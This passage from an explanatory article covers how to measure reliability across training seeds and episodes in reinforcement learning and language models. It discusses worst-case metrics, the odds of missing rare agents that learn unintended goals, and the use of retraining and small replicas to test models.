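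Clary and colleagues recommend playing many games with each trained agent and publishing the distribution of scores for a few seeds, which shows the variation within and between agents. They also recommend a statistical correction when a researcher picks the best of several agents, because chance inflates the best agent's average score, just as it inflated the maximum scores on Atari 100k. Testing the chosen agent on new games gives an unbiased score. Choosing an agent by its highest single score is worse than choosing by average, because it favours erratic agents over good ones.

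### Measures of spread and of the worst cases

Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, proposed separate measures for differences between runs and differences between episodes of one finished agent. They also measured how steadily a run improves during training.

| Source of variation | Spread | Worst cases |
|---|---|---|
| Between training runs | Distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the runs' scores | Average score of the worst runs |
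| Between episodes of one trained agent | Distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of its episode scores | Average score of its worst episodes |

The interquartile range measures spread but ignores the extremes. If 18 of 20 runs score 900 and two score 0, the 25th and 75th percentiles are both 900, so the range is zero despite the two failures. The average score of the worst 10 percent of runs, a measure from finance called conditional value at risk, is also zero, but here zero means that those runs failed.

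Chan and colleagues trained five algorithms 30 times on each of several simulated robot tasks, then tested each finished agent for 30 episodes. SAC and TD3, a successor to DDPG, had the best median returns, but their finished agents ranked relatively poorly on both variation between episodes and performance in the worst episodes. On 60 Atari games, the team had only five runs per game, so the "worst fifth" of runs was a single run.

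*Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) judges agents that defend computer networks by the spread between runs and by a fixed agent's worst episodes. It notes that a small spread between runs also helps someone who will use only one agent, because they need fewer runs to find a good one.

Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023), in *Beyond Expected Return*, focus on a single trained agent. They define policy reproducibility as how little an agent's return varies when it repeats a task under random disturbances. In their example, one robot cooks a superb breakfast 85 percent of the time and burns the eggs the other 15 percent, while another always cooks a slightly worse breakfast. The two have the same average return, but most people would prefer the second robot.

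They measure the spread with the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of an episode's return from the agent's median return. They then subtract a multiple of it from the average return:

$$\text{LCB} = \text{average return} - \alpha \times \text{spread}$$

The user chooses α. At zero the score is the ordinary average, and higher values penalize unpredictable agents more heavily.

However, the median absolute deviation can miss the problem in the breakfast example. If a superb breakfast scores 1 and a burnt one scores 0, the first robot's median score is 1. Because 85 percent of its breakfasts score exactly that, its median absolute deviation is 0. The second robot's is also 0, and no value of α separates the two robots. The average score of the worst 10 percent of breakfasts does separate them, because it is 0 for the first robot and 0.85 for the second.

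Flageat and colleagues compared SAC, TD3 and two versions of evolution strategies. Evolution strategies randomly change the network's weights and move towards changes that raise the return. One version, R-ES, also rewards consistency. They trained ten agents with each method on simulated robots and tested each agent 256 times. These are the results for Ant, a four-legged robot.

| Method | Return, random starts | Spread, random starts | Return, noisy actions | Spread, noisy actions |
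|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 7,269 | 1.70 | 6,752 | 119.22 |
| TD3 | 4,796 | 0.74 | 5,003 | 107.94 |
| Evolution strategies | 5,306 | 0.31 | 4,349 | 0.87 |
| R-ES | 5,156 | 0.11 | 4,790 | 0.55 |

The agents trained by evolution strategies were far more consistent, but SAC's return was higher, so R-ES comes out ahead only if the user puts a large weight α on consistency. That weight has to be about 17 with noisy actions and about 1,300 with random starts. Flageat and colleagues show the reversal at α = 2,000.

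The table also averages over each method's ten agents with the interquartile mean, which discards the worst ones. It therefore describes training methods, although the measure it averages describes a single agent. *PC-Gym* (2024), a set of simulated chemical plants, uses the same measure. It introduces the measure as a way to quantify variation between training runs, but then defines reproducibility as variation when one policy repeats a task. Readers have to check which kind of variation a published number refers to.

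All these measures normally use test conditions like those in training. *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (Fujimoto, Suetterlein et al., 2024) points out that earlier advice on reliability did not account for unfamiliar observations. A mouse that always runs to the corner would score perfectly on both consistency and worst-case performance if the cheese were always there.

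### Two ways to average 50 percent

Averages over agents are especially misleading when measuring preferences. Suppose two labs each train six agents and test each agent on 100 mazes, every one containing both the intended object and a rival object. The table gives the percentage of mazes in which each agent goes to the intended object.

| Lab | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Run 6 | Average |
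|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 56 | 45 | 51 | 43 | 52 | 53 | 50 |
| B | 98 | 3 | 96 | 2 | 99 | 2 | 50 |

Lab A's agents are all indifferent and differ by about as much as chance would produce in 100 mazes, while Lab B's agents have opposite preferences. Lab B can test its agents and keep one that works. Lab A has no good agent to choose, so it needs to change its training. Researchers therefore need to show the result of every run, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek did with one dot per agent.

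Even the figures for single runs can hide a pattern. An agent at 50 percent might choose at random, or it might always go to the object on the left. Having the agent play each maze four times would distinguish these cases. An agent that chooses at random picks the same object all four times in only one maze out of eight on average, while an agent that follows a fixed rule does so in every maze.

### The odds of missing a rare agent

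If a share p of runs produces an unwanted goal, the chance that at least one of n runs shows it is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

The table applies this to rates of 1 in 512 and 5 percent. The first is an estimate based on the single maze agent that strongly preferred a white gem. The last column gives the highest true rate compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with seeing no such agent.

| Runs | Chance of catching a 1-in-512 agent | Chance of catching a 5 percent agent | Highest plausible rate if none appears |
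|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6% | 14% | 63% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 23% | 45% |
| 10 | 1.9% | 40% | 26% |
| 30 | 5.7% | 79% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 18% | 99% | 3.0% |
| 355 | 50% | nearly 100% | 0.8% |
| 1,533 | 95% | nearly 100% | 0.2% |

The 45 percent figure for five runs means that if 45 percent of all agents had the unwanted goal, all five runs would still look fine 5 percent of the time (0.55⁵), so five clean runs are weak evidence against even a common fault. The runs also need different seeds, because repeating one seed can produce the same agent five times, as in the *GzDRL* hovering test.

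The rate of 1 in 512 is very uncertain, because one case in 512 runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 92. If the true rate is exactly 1 in 512, a repeat of the study would have a 37 percent chance of finding no such agent.

Failure rates near 5 percent also occur outside the colour mazes. About 5 percent of Patterson and colleagues' DQN agents did very badly on PuddleWorld, a simple navigation task, and a sample of ten runs would include none of them about 60 percent of the time. The team saw rare, catastrophic failures in nearly every environment it tested. In Cliff World, a few agents learned to jump off the cliff immediately in every episode.

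Training 1,533 agents to catch a rare one would take about 43 days of GPU time in the simplified maze, at 40 GPU minutes each, and seven years in the original maze, at 40 GPU hours each. Testing any particular agent in 100 mazes would be enough to reveal a strong preference.

Failures that are rare across training runs also affect deployment differently from failures that are rare across episodes. If an agent fails in 1 episode out of 512, a company that installs 10,000 copies of it will see occasional failures in all of them. If 1 training run in 512 produces an agent with the wrong goal, probably none of the company's copies will have that goal, but there is a small chance that all of them will.

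### Evidence that an agent learned the intended behaviour

Testing the agent on distinguishing levels gives the most direct evidence. If a mouse goes to the cheese in all of 300 mazes with the cheese away from the corner, its failure rate on such mazes is below 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The formula is the same as for runs.

These tests rule out only the rival goals that someone thought of. A claim that the agent "learned to find cheese" therefore also needs tests for colour, shape, size and background, or narrower wording.

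Retraining an agent with different seeds shows how reliably the training method produces good agents. Suppose a lab changes its training levels and the new agent passes every test. If 20 retrained copies also pass, the lab can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 14 percent of the agents the method produces would fail. If half the copies fail, the original agent is still good, but the lab was lucky and shouldn't recommend the method. To show that the new levels caused the improvement, the lab also needs to train copies on the old levels.

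Testing copies cannot replace testing the agent itself. A method that produces good agents 95 percent of the time could still have produced a bad one for the user. Test results for one agent also don't carry over to the next version. Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that an explanation of a model's behaviour may hold for one trained network and fail after retraining with another seed. A lab that retrains its agent every month therefore needs to repeat the tests every month, but it can reuse its estimate of the method's failure rate as long as the method stays the same.

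### Systems that are too expensive to retrain

Ramanauskas and Şimşek call it infeasible to retrain frontier models dozens of times. This limits what a developer can claim about a training method, but it doesn't affect tests on the finished model, which require no retraining.

Some developers who can't afford to retrain with several seeds sample repeatedly from one trained model instead. *SHARD* (2026), which describes a method for making language models safer without making them less helpful, generated five answers to each of 50 prompts from one fixed model. The paper states that this measures only the randomness in the answers and is no substitute for retraining.

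Repeating only the last stage of training is more informative. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports three fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model, each with a different seed. All three resulting models reasoned in Greek, as intended, but the share of answers that left out the required final line ranged from 3 to 41 percent. A single run would have correctly shown that the model learned to reason in Greek, but could have given a very wrong estimate of how often it left out the final line.

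Smaller replicas take even less compute to train, but their results may not carry over to the large model. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was consistent between seeds, except that two of the ten largest models, and none of the 40 smaller ones, had sudden drops in performance. If outliers were equally common at every size, both would be among the ten largest models only 3.7 percent of the time. A lab that had judged the stability of the largest models from the smaller ones would have overestimated it.

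The small models were still useful for recognizing a bad run. Van der Wal and colleagues summarized each saved network by statistics of its weights and grouped the results into five states. Stable runs moved through the states in order, while the two outliers returned to an earlier state. State models fitted to the runs with 31, 70 or 160 million parameters identified the two bad runs at 410 million, but those fitted to the 14-million-parameter runs didn't. Reliable predictions required data from at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, too late to save much compute.

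The same models also disagreed on many individual answers despite similar accuracy. On two sets of science questions, agreement between seeds was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. With four equally common answer options, this means two models gave the same answer to about 63 percent of the questions.

Small replicas may exaggerate ordinary differences between seeds. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the probabilities that models from different seeds assign to the next word. Late in training, larger models became more alike again, while smaller ones did not. Small models can also understate the risk of a failed run, so no single correction factor will turn their results into a forecast for a large model. Both studies concern pretraining, and reinforcement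 learning may scale differently.

Full-size copies also rarely repeat the original procedure exactly. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained 25 copies of Google's language model BERT, each taking about 4.5 days on 16 specialized chips. The original scored within the range of the copies on most tasks, but it beat all 25 at recognizing duplicate questions and did worse than all of them at answering questions about a passage. Sellam and colleagues attribute these exceptions to some mix of chance and differences in training, since the original data were not available. They released the copies so that other researchers can check, for example, whether a proposed fix for gender bias works across all 25 or only by chance on one.

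When an agent is too large to retrain, small copies may be most useful for finding new tests. A lab could train 20 small agents with different seeds, search thousands of unusual levels for ones on which they disagree, and then run the large agent on those levels. In the maze study, agents disagreed in this way on the levels with red and green lines. Nobody has to guess the rival goal in advance, but the search will find nothing if every copy has learned the same wrong goal, as in CoinRun.
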